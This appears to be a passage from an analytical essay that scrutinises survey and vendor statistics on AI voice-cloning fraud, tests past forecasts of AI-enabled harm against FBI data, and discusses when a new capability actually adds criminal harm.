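Fourteen percent of American adults is about 37 million people. McAfee described the scam as a new threat it had observed in the first months of 2023, so tens of millions of Americans would have had to encounter it almost as soon as good cloning tools went on sale. McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2026) makes this even harder to believe. One in ten Americans surveyed said they had experienced a voice-clone scam, even though the definition now included imitations of celebrities. The share of people who have ever experienced a scam should not fall from 14 to 10 percent while the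 scam becomes easier to carry out. The samples or questions may have differed, but then neither number reliably measures the crime.

### Who the 77 percent are

McAfee's claim that 77 percent of victims lost money depends on who counts as a victim. If victims are all the respondents who said the scam had happened to them, there were about 700 across the seven countries, including 141 in the United States. McAfee's finding that 11 percent of American victims lost between $5,000 and $15,000 would then come from about 16 people.

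The two headline figures are also hard to believe together. If 14 percent of American adults had experienced the scam and 77 percent of those had paid, nearly 29 million people would have lost money to cloned voices by April 2023. Gallup estimates that 15 million people lost money to scams of every kind in 2025.

People who lose money to a scam call may be more likely to remember it than people who hang up. Suppose 1,000 people receive a call, 900 hang up and forget it, and 77 of the other 100 pay. A survey that counts only the people who remember the call would find that 77 percent of victims lost money, although only 7.7 percent of the people who were called did.

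Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* leaves out this difference in the rest of its headline, "77% of People Who Received One Lost Money". McAfee's own examples, however, are five accounts reprinted from readers' comments on an FTC article, and none of them describes a payment.

McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse 2025* (2025) has the same problem on a larger scale. It reports that 87 percent of people "targeted by a scam" lost money. Almost everyone with a phone has received a fraudulent text message, and most of those people lost no money. The figure makes sense only if it describes people who had already fallen for a scam.

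### Why surveys exaggerate rare crimes

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains how such results arise even when most people answer honestly. It uses the example of surveys on sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. This is impossible in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. Most of the difference comes from a few men who claim a hundred partners or more. Researchers can detect the error by comparing the men's answers with the women's, but fraud surveys have no second set of answers to compare.

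Exaggerated losses have a similar effect. In a survey like Gallup's, one large claim can add billions of dollars to the national total, and nothing cancels out an inflated claim because nobody can report a loss below zero. The FTC threw out two answers from a 2006 identity theft survey of almost 5,000 people. Keeping them would have roughly tripled the estimate.

Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median. They argue that once the average is more than about four times the median, a reliable estimate needs an impractically large sample. Gallup's average household loss was about 11 times its median, so its national total may also be unreliable, even though Gallup published far more of its method than McAfee did.

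For a question about voice cloning, false answers matter even more than exaggerated losses. Suppose a pollster asks 10,000 people whether they have received a scam call with a cloned voice. The true rate is 0.5 percent, so 50 people have, and all of them say yes. Among the other 9,950, 2 percent also say yes, because they misread the question, took an ordinary impostor for a clone or made up a story. That adds 199 false answers. The survey result is

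(50 + 199) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.5 percent.

The result is five times the true rate, and four out of five people who said yes were wrong. A larger sample would not help, because the number of false answers would grow with it. The survey would also be poor at detecting change:

| True rate | False yes answers among everyone else | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 1.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
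| 0.5% | 3% | 3.5% |

If the share of people who are victims doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent, the survey result would rise by only a fifth. If that share stayed the same but news coverage raised the share of non-victims who wrongly report being victims from 2 to 3 percent, the result would rise by two-fifths. Victims who fail to notice a clone lower the result only slightly. If half of the 50 real victims missed it, the survey would count 25 fewer victims but still include all 199 false reports.

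Two percent may be too low for this particular question, since people who received a call from a human impostor may sincerely blame AI.

People also choose whether to answer a survey. Florêncio and Herley show that if victims of a rare crime are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey will overstate the crime's rate about fivefold. They think this helps explain why a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner found ten times as many victims as other methods did.

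### Three seconds of audio

The three-second claim has a better basis. Microsoft's VALL-E paper described cloning from a three-second sample in January 2023, before McAfee made the claim. That April, McAfee's researchers used a free tool to clone a colleague's voice from three to four seconds of speech and estimated the match at 85 percent.

McAfee's researchers rated the likeness of voice clones as low, medium or high, with "high" starting at 85 percent. The 85 percent figure did not come from a panel of listeners or a speaker-recognition program. The researchers needed more work to reach an estimated 95 percent, and they found distinctive voices harder to copy.

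Most of these details disappeared within the month. McAfee's *AI Voice Scam Survey*, a fact sheet for journalists, stated that cloning "only takes three seconds of audio". Neowin, a technology news site, wrote that AI could mimic anybody's voice from three seconds of audio, and Entrepreneur reported the estimated match as "85% accuracy".

Even an accurate statistic on how much audio is needed to clone a voice would describe only what the software requires. Google's researchers could already make a rough clone from five seconds of audio in 2018, so the length of the sample explains very little of any later change in fraud.

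### From a press release to a research paper

McAfee's press release said that a quarter of adults had experienced an AI voice scam, and explained in the same sentence that this included people who only knew someone affected. Some headlines left out that explanation. MarTech Series' *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise* used the phrase "1 in 4 Adults Impacted". Neowin's headline also described 25 percent of adults as "affected", although the article correctly separated the 10 percent who had experienced a scam themselves from the 15 percent who knew someone who had.

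The figure reached AI research in January 2026. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, argues that rules based on computing power will miss dangerous uses of small AI models. Puri estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of attack, each modelled on a historical case. In the heading for one case, Puri describes voice-cloning fraud as "affecting ∼25% of Americans", which would be about 67 million adults.

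The heading counts people who only know a victim as victims themselves. The text under it mentions both groups, but both the heading and the text give 25 percent as the figure for American adults. McAfee's 25 percent was the average for seven countries, and its American figure was 32 percent.

The mistake does not affect Puri's main calculation, which estimates the computing power needed to transcribe a few seconds of a victim's speech, compose a reply and speak it in a cloned voice within one or two seconds. Ordinary consumer hardware can do this, however many victims there are. But Puri also used historical cases to connect each simulated attack to an event with known social impact, and for voice cloning that evidence is the McAfee survey. Later authors can now cite a RAND researcher for a number that came from a software company's online poll.

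Other evidence in the paper has similar weaknesses. Puri cites a 1,265 percent rise in phishing from SlashNext, which sells protection against phishing. Puri also writes that the FBI named generative AI as a key driver of the $2.9 billion lost to business email compromise in 2023. The section on that crime in the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report* discusses hijacked email accounts and cryptocurrency platforms but does not mention AI. The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals use generative AI for fraud, but that warning does not show how much of the 2023 losses AI caused.

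Vendors can also change the meaning of a police figure when they repeat it. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) reports that victims lost over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams "where criminals use voice cloning". The FBI's wording leaves unclear whether the $5 million covers all distress scams or only those that used cloned voices. Trend Micro, which sells security software, chose the reading that attributes the whole loss to cloning.

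### A rise of 1,300 percent

Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) gives the numbers behind its best-known percentage. Deepfake attacks on its customers rose from one every two days to seven a day, so the increase was

(7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 13, or 1,300 percent.

If the starting point had been one attack a day, the same seven a day would have been a rise of 600 percent. Pindrop also reports a fraud attempt of some kind every 46 seconds, or nearly 1,900 a day, and seven is about 0.4 percent of that. By a separate count, machine-generated voices accounted for 0.90 percent of confirmed fraud in 2024, reaching almost 2 percent in the last quarter.

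A journalist could have taken a very different growth rate from the same publication:

| What Pindrop measured | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated or replayed voices, share of all calls, first to last quarter of 2024 | 0.12% | 2.11% | About 1,660% |
| Deepfake attacks per day, over one year | 0.5 | 7 | 1,300% |
| Such attacks per day on large banks, first to last quarter of 2024 | 1.6 | 5.5 | About 240% |
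| Fraud of any kind, share of all calls, 2023 to 2024 | 1 in 756 | 1 in 599 | 26% |

Many of the calls behind these figures did not involve voice cloning. Pindrop's machine-generated category includes replayed recordings, which were about twice as common as synthetic speech among all calls. Pindrop acknowledges that some apparent replays may be a television in the background. Synthetic speech also need not imitate a particular person. One gang used a text-to-speech program to request refunds from a retailer, probably to hide the callers' identities or get around a language barrier.

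Better detection could also account for part of the rise. Pindrop trained its detector on 120 speech-generating tools in 2023 and 500 in 2024, so it could probably recognize fakes it would have missed a year earlier. False alarms can inflate a rate this low too. A detector that wrongly flagged one genuine call in 500 would produce a rate of 0.2 percent even if no calls were fake, which is more than the 0.12 percent Pindrop reported for early 2024. Confirmed fraud is better evidence because someone has established that the caller was a criminal.

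Pindrop's customers are not a random sample of companies, since a company with a serious fraud problem has more reason to buy its products. The mix of customers also affects the average. Fraud made up one in 127 calls to retailers but only one in 4,359 calls to insurers, so if Pindrop signed up more retailers, its overall fraud rate would rise even if no more fraud took place. All these calls were to companies, so the 1,300 percent figure does not show how often families receive calls from people posing as relatives.

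Attacks also don't always cause losses. Pindrop estimated that American call centres could face a "fraud risk" of $44.5 billion in 2025, more than twice the losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI that year. If a criminal tries to empty an account containing $50,000 and the bank's employee refuses, $50,000 was at risk but nobody lost anything. The total at risk can therefore grow even if banks stop every attempt.

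Pindrop also repeats a survey finding that 92 percent of businesses have lost money to deepfakes. In 2025, 0.42 percent of Coalition's policyholders made a claim for funds transfer fraud of any kind. Small losses may never become claims, but that can hardly explain why the first figure is more than 200 times the second.

### Forty billion dollars by 2027

Deloitte predicted that generative AI could "enable" $40 billion of fraud losses in the United States in 2027, compared with $12.3 billion in 2023. Its staff took the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks and scored each for exposure to generative AI. They then used past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's own fraud specialists to assign growth rates to the types under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Deloitte's article doesn't give the scores or the individual growth rates.

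Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is 98 percent of the $12.5 billion in losses that the FBI recorded for internet crime of every kind in 2023. It cannot be a total for AI fraud, because the FBI had no label for AI-related complaints that year. The remaining 2 percent may be losses without a listed crime type, which also left a gap in the FBI's tables for 2025.

Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32 percent a year, but four years at that rate would turn $12.3 billion into $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take about 34 percent a year. The table uses Deloitte's 32 percent. The 2024 total is calculated from the 26 percent increase that PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reported for 2025.

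| Year | Deloitte's path at 32% a year | All losses reported to the FBI | AI-related losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | Not counted |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion | Not counted |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | | |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | | |

As a forecast of losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI, Deloitte's projection was within 3 percent of the 2025 total, but a forecast that ignored generative AI could have been about as accurate. Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 37 percent a year, and continuing that trend gives $23.6 billion for 2025 and $44.6 billion for 2027. Losses grew faster before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 (about 43 percent a year from 2019 to 2022) than in the three years afterwards (an average of 27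 percent a year).

As a forecast of fraud committed with AI, the projection was far too high. The $21.4 billion for 2025 is about 24 times the $893 million in AI-related losses the FBI recorded. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the bureau believes its AI count may be too low. But the projected amount is larger than all the losses reported to the FBI, so it would be too high even if criminals had used AI in every case.

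Deloitte's word "enable" could also mean that AI causes the growth above the 2023 level. Reported losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025, close to the $9.1 billion that Deloitte's projection implies. But AI caused all of that increase only if losses would otherwise have stopped growing in 2023, after years of rapid growth. Even if none of the recorded AI-related frauds would have happened without AI, they account for only about 11 percent of the increase. Frauds in which victims didn't notice the AI could raise that share, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the rest.

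The projection for email fraud is easier to check. Deloitte estimated that email fraud using generative AI could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario, and it introduced this figure with the FBI's $2.7 billion total for business email compromise in 2022. Reported losses to that crime rose only from $2.9 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, and would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion. Email fraud is one of the crimes in which a cloned executive's voice should help most, so this miss is more informative about voice cloning than the accurate total.

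The projection became less precise as others repeated it. Auto Finance News described both the $40 billion and the $12.3 billion as losses "tied to gen AI", which wrongly implies large AI fraud losses in 2023. Quartz called them banking losses, although the FBI's figures come from complaints by people and businesses of all kinds. Pindrop quoted the projection fairly accurately in its introduction, as a reason to invest in detecting deepfakes. In a brochure on digital fraud, Deloitte itself credited the estimate to the wrong Deloitte research centre.

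Biometric Update was more careful and included Deloitte's conservative scenario, in which losses grow roughly 16 percent a year to about $22 billion in 2027. That scenario was too low for internet crime as a whole, because total reported losses had nearly reached that level by 2025. It was still far above any losses recorded for AI.

### What the vendors can see

Vendors do have evidence that the police lack. When a bank employee refuses a suspicious caller, there is no loss to report, so the attempt will probably never appear in the FBI's figures. Even victims who lose a great deal may not report it. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware group, it found that only about 20 percent of the group's victims had reported the crime. A company that screens calls for dozens of banks can also notice a new method before it causes large losses, which helps customers who need to stop attacks before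 the next year's crime statistics are published.

Pindrop can also analyse the sound of a call, which is better evidence of synthetic speech than a frightened person's memory. Its finding that machine-generated voices made up 0.90 percent of confirmed fraud is probably more useful than any police figure on calls to banks. Its forecasts are not always too high. It predicted that the fraud rate would rise by 4 percent in 2024, but the rate rose by 26 percent.

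The same data offer some evidence about what cloning adds to phone fraud. Fraud rose from one in 1,199 calls in 2021 to one in 857 in 2022, a 40 percent increase and the largest in recent years, before cheap and convincing cloning was available. Criminals who can answer a bank's security questions may not need to clone the customer's voice, and in 2,490 fraud calls to ten financial institutions, they answered correctly 53 percent of the time on average.

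Vendors could make their evidence much stronger without revealing anything about individual customers. They could follow the same group of companies from year to year, publish their detectors' error rates, separate clones of real customers from replays and generic voices, and report how much money criminals took. Until they do, their data are best used to learn which methods criminals are trying, and any estimates of harm based on them need great caution.

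### A checklist for the next figure

1. Find the first publication and read the question or method. Florêncio and Herley give no weight to a survey that does not disclose its method, and that is a sensible rule for projections too.
2. Identify the group behind the percentage. It could be all adults, everyone who received a call, people who call themselves victims, or one company's customers.
3. Replace any growth rate with the numbers before and after, and compare both with the total amount of fraud.
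4. Check whether the money left someone's account. Attempts, money at risk and projected losses do not count as realized harm.
5. Ask how anyone knew that the voice was a clone. A recording and a detector with a published error rate are much better evidence than a victim's impression.
6. If a survey finds that only a few percent of people experienced something, work out what the result would be if 2 percent of the others had answered yes by mistake. For losses, look for the median as well as the average.
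7. Compare the figure with a total that it cannot exceed, such as all reported internet crime.

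## How well the forecasts did and what follows for other AI capabilities

A forecaster can be right about a type of crime and wrong about its size, so the table scores each of the twelve forecasts separately on five points: the direction of the harm, its victims, its size, its timing, and how it came about. "Not stated" means the forecaster made no claim on that point. "No data" means the forecaster made a claim, but the figures needed to check it are missing.

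| Forecast | Direction | Victims | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borges Rey: recordings become harder to rely on | No data | No data | Not stated | Not stated | No data |
| Brundage and colleagues: attackers impersonate people with synthetic speech | Right | Not stated | Not stated | Probably right | No data |
| Chesney and Citron: a well-timed fake tips an election | Attempts only | Right | No proven case | Not stated | Mostly wrong so far |
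| Chesney and Citron: fake audio makes kidnapping hoaxes pay better | Probably right | Right | Not stated | Not stated | No data |
| Charlet and Citron: malicious content about a 2020 candidate | Right | Right | Not stated | Right | Simple editing was enough |
| University College London: impersonation is the most serious AI crime | No data | Partly right | No data | Open until 2034 | No data |
| Europol: up to 90 percent of online content is synthetic | No data | Not stated | No data | Due at the end of 2026 | Not stated |
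| Kapoor and Narayanan: no tidal wave of misinformation | Right so far | Not stated | Right so far | Not stated | Partly right |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: little effect on misinformation | Probably right so far | Not stated | Probably right so far | Not stated | Partly right |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation is the most severe risk | Too vague | Too vague | Too vague | Period has ended | Not stated |
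| Altman: a fraud crisis as AI defeats voice checks | No data | No data | No sign of a crisis | Too vague | No data |
| Lyu: scammers use avatars that respond in real time | No data | Not stated | Not stated | Due at the end of 2026 | No data |

Forecasters did best at naming kinds of attack. By February 2023, the end of the period Brundage and colleagues considered, an insurer and Emirati investigators had each attributed a company fraud to synthetic speech, though on weak evidence. Charlet and Citron's forecast came true in March 2020, when Twitter labelled an edited video of Joe Biden as manipulated. The video was edited without AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that fears about AI in the 2020 election were not borne out.

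Hardly any forecasters gave a number, so most can't be judged on the size of the harm they predicted. Words like "wave" and "crisis" do suggest larger losses than the $9 million to $244 million a year that Americans probably lose to scams using cloned voices of relatives, colleagues and business contacts. Deloitte gave a dollar figure, and its projected path put 2025 losses at about 24 times the AI-related losses the FBI recorded.

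Several forecasters were wrong about how the harm would work, or little evidence supports them. Chesney and Citron expected the correction to an election fake to come too late, but in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland it came before the vote. Altman expected criminals to fool banks by imitating customers. The FBI recorded about 4,700 account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but its alert about them describes criminals who fool customers by imitating the bank's support staff.

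The sceptics did better on elections, but their forecasts are also hard to settle. A forecast that there will be no tidal wave can never be confirmed if it has no end date. Their evidence also mostly counts fakes, although their claim was about what people see and believe. Kramer's robocalls also showed that distribution can be cheap.

### Prevented, hidden or late

People who expected more harm than has been recorded can explain the gap in three ways: warnings and defences worked, the harm happened but wasn't counted, or it is still to come. More than one of these could be true.

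If warnings prevented the harm, losses should have fallen after people heard them, while attempts stayed high. The timing doesn't fit well, because most of the fall in distress-scam losses among people over 60 came in 2022, before the FTC's alert of March 2023. Losses then appear to have risen in 2025, just after the FBI's alert of December 2024, though publicity may have prompted more complaints. Experiments show that warnings can change behaviour, but nobody counts the attempted calls to families, so we can't check whether attempts stayed high.

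Prevention can be estimated. The FBI says Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. A similar estimate for cloned-voice calls would be much better evidence of prevention than a fall in complaints.

Shaina Raza considers in *The Deepfakes We Missed* whether research on detecting deepfakes prevented the predicted election disaster, and gives good reasons to doubt it. Journalists, investigators and ordinary users caught the best-known fakes. The big platforms' reports for 2024 do not document detectors in use on the scale required, and there is no record of detectors suppressing fakes before they could do damage. But this argument covers only detection software. Years of warnings may well have prepared journalists and officials to respond faster to the Slovak and New Hampshire fakes.

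Losses are certainly undercounted, but how large the undercount could be depends on the crime. If the FBI's $5 million covers all distress scams, losses from cloned voices in those scams would be at most $39 million, even if every caller used a clone and the highest multiplier for unreported losses applies. The undercount could be larger for business email compromise. AI-related complaints account for 1 percent of its $3.05 billion in losses, and if unnoticed clones played a part in another 10 percent, that would add about $305 million. The New York indictment is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

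Victims may not know whether a criminal used AI, but criminals do, so their discussions are a useful source of evidence. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, an English-language darknet forum, for 32 AI-related expressions. "Deepfake" produced 218 matches. The other expressions for synthetic media, including "voice cloning" and ElevenLabs, produced 24 in total. A large hidden trade in cloned voices would probably have produced more matches, though gangs that phone families may organize elsewhere.

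If the harm is only late, the newest figures should show growth, and there are some signs of it. Distress-scam losses may have nearly doubled in 2025, and machine-generated voices made up a larger share of Pindrop's confirmed fraud at the end of 2024 than over the whole year. On Dread, the community that discusses attacks on banks did not mention AI until May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money-laundering community took 27 months. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) offers a reason for such delays: new criminal methods mature slowly because criminals have no outside investors, learn slowly from one another and lose people to the police.

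Some of the gap is therefore probably due to harm arriving later than predicted. But that explanation can excuse any failed forecast indefinitely, so anyone who relies on it should set a new deadline for the harm to appear. The FBI's report on 2026 will be the first chance to compare two years of AI-related complaints.

### Harm that the researchers were not watching

Raza's own explanation is that deepfakes did cause serious harm, but mostly to people whom researchers were not trying to protect. Of the 438 papers on deepfake detection that Raza collected, 389 addressed a named threat, and 71 percent of those concerned video of public figures. Almost all the others concerned audio. Only one paper dealt with sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, one dealt with fakes spread through private messages, and none dealt with detecting a fake during a live call.

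The imbalance is probably real, though the exact percentage is uncertain. A program sorted the papers by keywords, and nobody checked a sample by hand. But Raza set the program to resolve ties against the paper's thesis, and calculated that public-figure video would still account for about half of the papers even if every doubtful paper belonged in another category. The search also found few papers from security conferences, where work on scams and abuse is more likely to appear.

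Raza's best evidence of harm concerns sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80 percent of the suspects police identified were minors.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. Raza cites IC3 as evidence that fraud using synthetic media is growing rapidly, with reported losses "in the billions", but the FBI's total for every reported use of AI in 2025 is $893 million. The figure reaches billions only if it includes frauds with no reported AI, such as the rest of business email compromise, and Raza's appendix excludes those frauds. Raza also writes that IC3 has flagged such cases since 2022, but the FBI began using its AI label only in 2025, so the labelled data cannot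 show the growth that Raza describes. These errors don't overturn the case for moving research towards neglected harms, because that case rests mainly on the sexual images.

Harm from fraud has also exceeded expectations. None of the twelve forecasts mentions investment scams, which account for $632 million of the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI. Companies that build AI may give malicious use even less attention. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), malicious use accounts for over 22 percent of the harms in a database of AI incidents, but only 17 percent of the risks that researchers list and 4 percent of those that developers list for their own models. Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to report, so the 22 percent may be too high, but the developers' 4 percent still looks far too low.

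### When a capability adds much harm

Voice cloning may have added little to fraud for a simpler reason, which is that criminals were already managing without it. The general argument has four premises:

1. A crime takes several steps, and the hardest one limits how much of it criminals can commit.
2. A new capability makes some steps easier and leaves the rest as they were.
3. If the hardest step stays as hard as before, easing the others adds little harm.
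4. Criminals cannot easily switch to another crime in which the eased step was the hardest one.

It follows that a capability adds much harm only where it removes the step that was limiting criminals.

The first premise has good support in bank fraud. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that stealing passwords is much easier than emptying accounts, because a bank can reverse a transfer that the customer never made. Thieves therefore need money mules, and *Phishing and Money Mules* identifies recruiting them as the bottleneck in online fraud. However, while experienced gangs lack mules, a beginner may lack skill. With a better voice clone, a criminal could also persuade each victim to send more, which would raise losses even if the number of payments stayed the same.

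Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because it makes it easier for scammers to collect payment. Transfers are hard to reverse and don't require a money mule's bank account. People over 60 reported $1.65 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency in 2023 and $4.35 billion in 2025. That increase equals about 60 percent of the rise in their total reported losses. Cryptocurrency was also involved in 74 percent of the AI-related losses reported by people of all ages. These figures don't prove that cryptocurrency caused the growth, but they are what we would expect if the argument is right.

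The Dread data also fit the argument. AI came up in 1.04 percent of posts and comments in the hacking community. At that rate, it would have come up about 67 times in the community on attacking banks and about 117 times in the laundering community. It came up three times in the first and five in the second. Posts about laundering drew more replies than posts on any other topic, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the complexity of laundering. But how often people discuss AI is only a rough guide to how much they use it, and they may discuss it in the hacking community and then apply it elsewhere.

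The fourth premise is the weakest, since criminals do change crimes when a new one pays. The argument can also become circular, because if a capability causes little harm, an analyst can always say afterwards that some other step was the limit. The argument is useful only if the analyst names the limiting step in advance. Studies of what is technically possible can help by ruling steps out. Puri calculated that ten older graphics chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could run any of the AI attacks in his simulations. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be what limits fraudsters, and even cheaper computing should add little harm.

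### Sexual images, phishing, hacking and biology

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of AI removing the step that limited misuse. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs a photograph, a fake image and a group chat, and before AI, making a convincing fake took skill and time. The victim doesn't have to believe anything or send any money, so nothing difficult remains once software makes the image. A steep rise should follow, and the figures from Britain and South Korea show one. An offender who wants money still has to get the victim to pay, and only about 2 percent of the extortion complaints that the FBI received in 2025 were AI-related.

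AI-written phishing is harder to judge. Criminals could already send a copied template to millions of people, so better writing should add little to mass phishing. But messages tailored to one person used to need a skilled writer, and AI could remove that limit. Puri cites an experiment in which an AI model wrote such emails as persuasively as human experts did. The FBI's data can't show how much AI has added to phishing. Only 803 of its 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, but victims can rarely tell whether AI wrote an email. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. That rise is so abrupt that a change in how the FBI records complaints seems a more likely cause than AI.

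For hacking, the best evidence on ordinary criminals comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that skilled criminals used AI much as other programmers do, to check errors and write routine code. Beginners got little from it because they could already download working attack scripts. AI made more difference in running fake accounts, writing approach emails and some romance scams, which had been limited by the amount of tedious work involved. Of 3,611 ransomware complaints in the FBI's figures, 16 mentioned AI, though victims of a break-in are even less likely than phishing victims to know whether AI was used.

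These findings date quickly. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, and models have since become much better at carrying out long technical tasks on their own. The limiting-step argument works best when a capability eases one step, but an AI agent that can find a flaw, break in, steal the data and negotiate the ransom eases most of the steps at once. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical version of this, a criminal gang "in a box" that one person could run. If it becomes practical, forum posts from 2025 will be a poor guide to the harm.

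Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

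AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This suggests that finding information was not the main obstacle in the laboratory, where people also had to keep cells alive and free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But the models also gave many wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use, and newer models may not make those mistakes.

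The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis done after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

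Experts had expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting, predicted 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, so the ranking is tentative, but all three overestimated what AI would add. As with voice cloning, the tool's strong performance in tests was a poor guide to what people would achieve with it.

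### Why fraud says little about catastrophe

Fraud happens thousands of times a day, so a few years of data reveal a lot about its usual size. The same number of quiet years reveals much less about a rare disaster. If a catastrophe had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent.

Ten quiet years would therefore be the likeliest outcome even though the danger was serious.

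A rare event can also matter more than all the frequent ones. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, which multiplied by $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $3 billion, about 12 times the high estimate for cloned voices of relatives and colleagues. The forecasters said they would raise the probability to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. That would add $4 billion to the expected loss, although most years would still pass without an outbreak that large.

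Defenders can also learn from fraud as it happens. A bank that loses money to a new trick can change its checks the following week, but defenders may not get a second chance to stop a pandemic. So the voice-cloning record is a fair reason to doubt predictions of sudden, enormous growth in common crimes, but not to dismiss warnings about biological weapons.

AI capabilities also change between a forecast and the harm it predicts. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them are improving. After seeing the result, the forecasters still expected the success rate with AI to reach 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. The effect of voice cloning could also grow if software takes over the whole conversation.

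### A forecast that can be scored

A good forecast includes the current value, a range with a probability, a date, and the publication that will be used to check it. It should also be compared with the simplest alternative, a forecast of no change.

Improving on the previous rate as a prediction is harder than it sounds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would produce different kinds of disallowed content in public use. The researchers registered forecasts in advance and later corrected some of the estimates. The corrected forecasts were closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in six of ten categories. For hateful content, the forecast was 25.1 cases per 100,000 responses, the previous rate was 17.9 and the actual rate was 39.0. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5, while the previous rate of 56.0 was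 much closer to the actual 63.4.

The table sets out a forecast for voice cloning in two parts. The probabilities are judgements, informed by the FBI's past figures.

| | Fake relatives | Familiar voices compared with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | FBI's annual report on 2027 | FBI's annual report on 2027 |
| Quantity | Reported losses to distress scams, with or without cloning | Losses to business email compromise, divided by combined losses to tech support and government impersonation |
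| Value in 2025 | About $5 million | 1.04 |
| Median forecast | $7 million | 0.9 |
| 80 percent range | $2 million to $20 million | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Chance of a very high value | 3 percent above $100 million | 3 percent above 2.0 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

The range for fake relatives is based on earlier changes in reported losses, which fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2023 and roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, although the FBI's figures for those years cover different age groups. Similar changes from $5 million would give a range of about $2 million to $11 million. The forecast's upper end is higher, at $20 million, because automated callers could make these scams much cheaper to run. This part of the forecast assumes that the $5 million covers all distress scams. If the FBI publishes no figure for them, or says that its figure covers only cloned voices,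 the forecast is void.

The ratio helps separate the effect of cloning from the general growth of fraud, because a familiar voice helps someone posing as a boss more than someone posing as a technician. It fell from 2.6 in 2022 to 1.04 in 2025. It should rise if cloning begins to add a lot of harm, but it could also rise for other reasons, such as a crackdown on fake tech support. A value above 1.3 would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that cloning was the cause.

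Someone who expects a wave of harm can fill in the same table with different probabilities. A simple way to compare forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of distress-scam losses above $100 million at 40 percent, compared with 3 percent in the table. If losses stay below that level, the alarmed forecaster scores 0.16 and the table's forecast scores 0.0009. If losses exceed it, the scores are 0.36 and 0.94.
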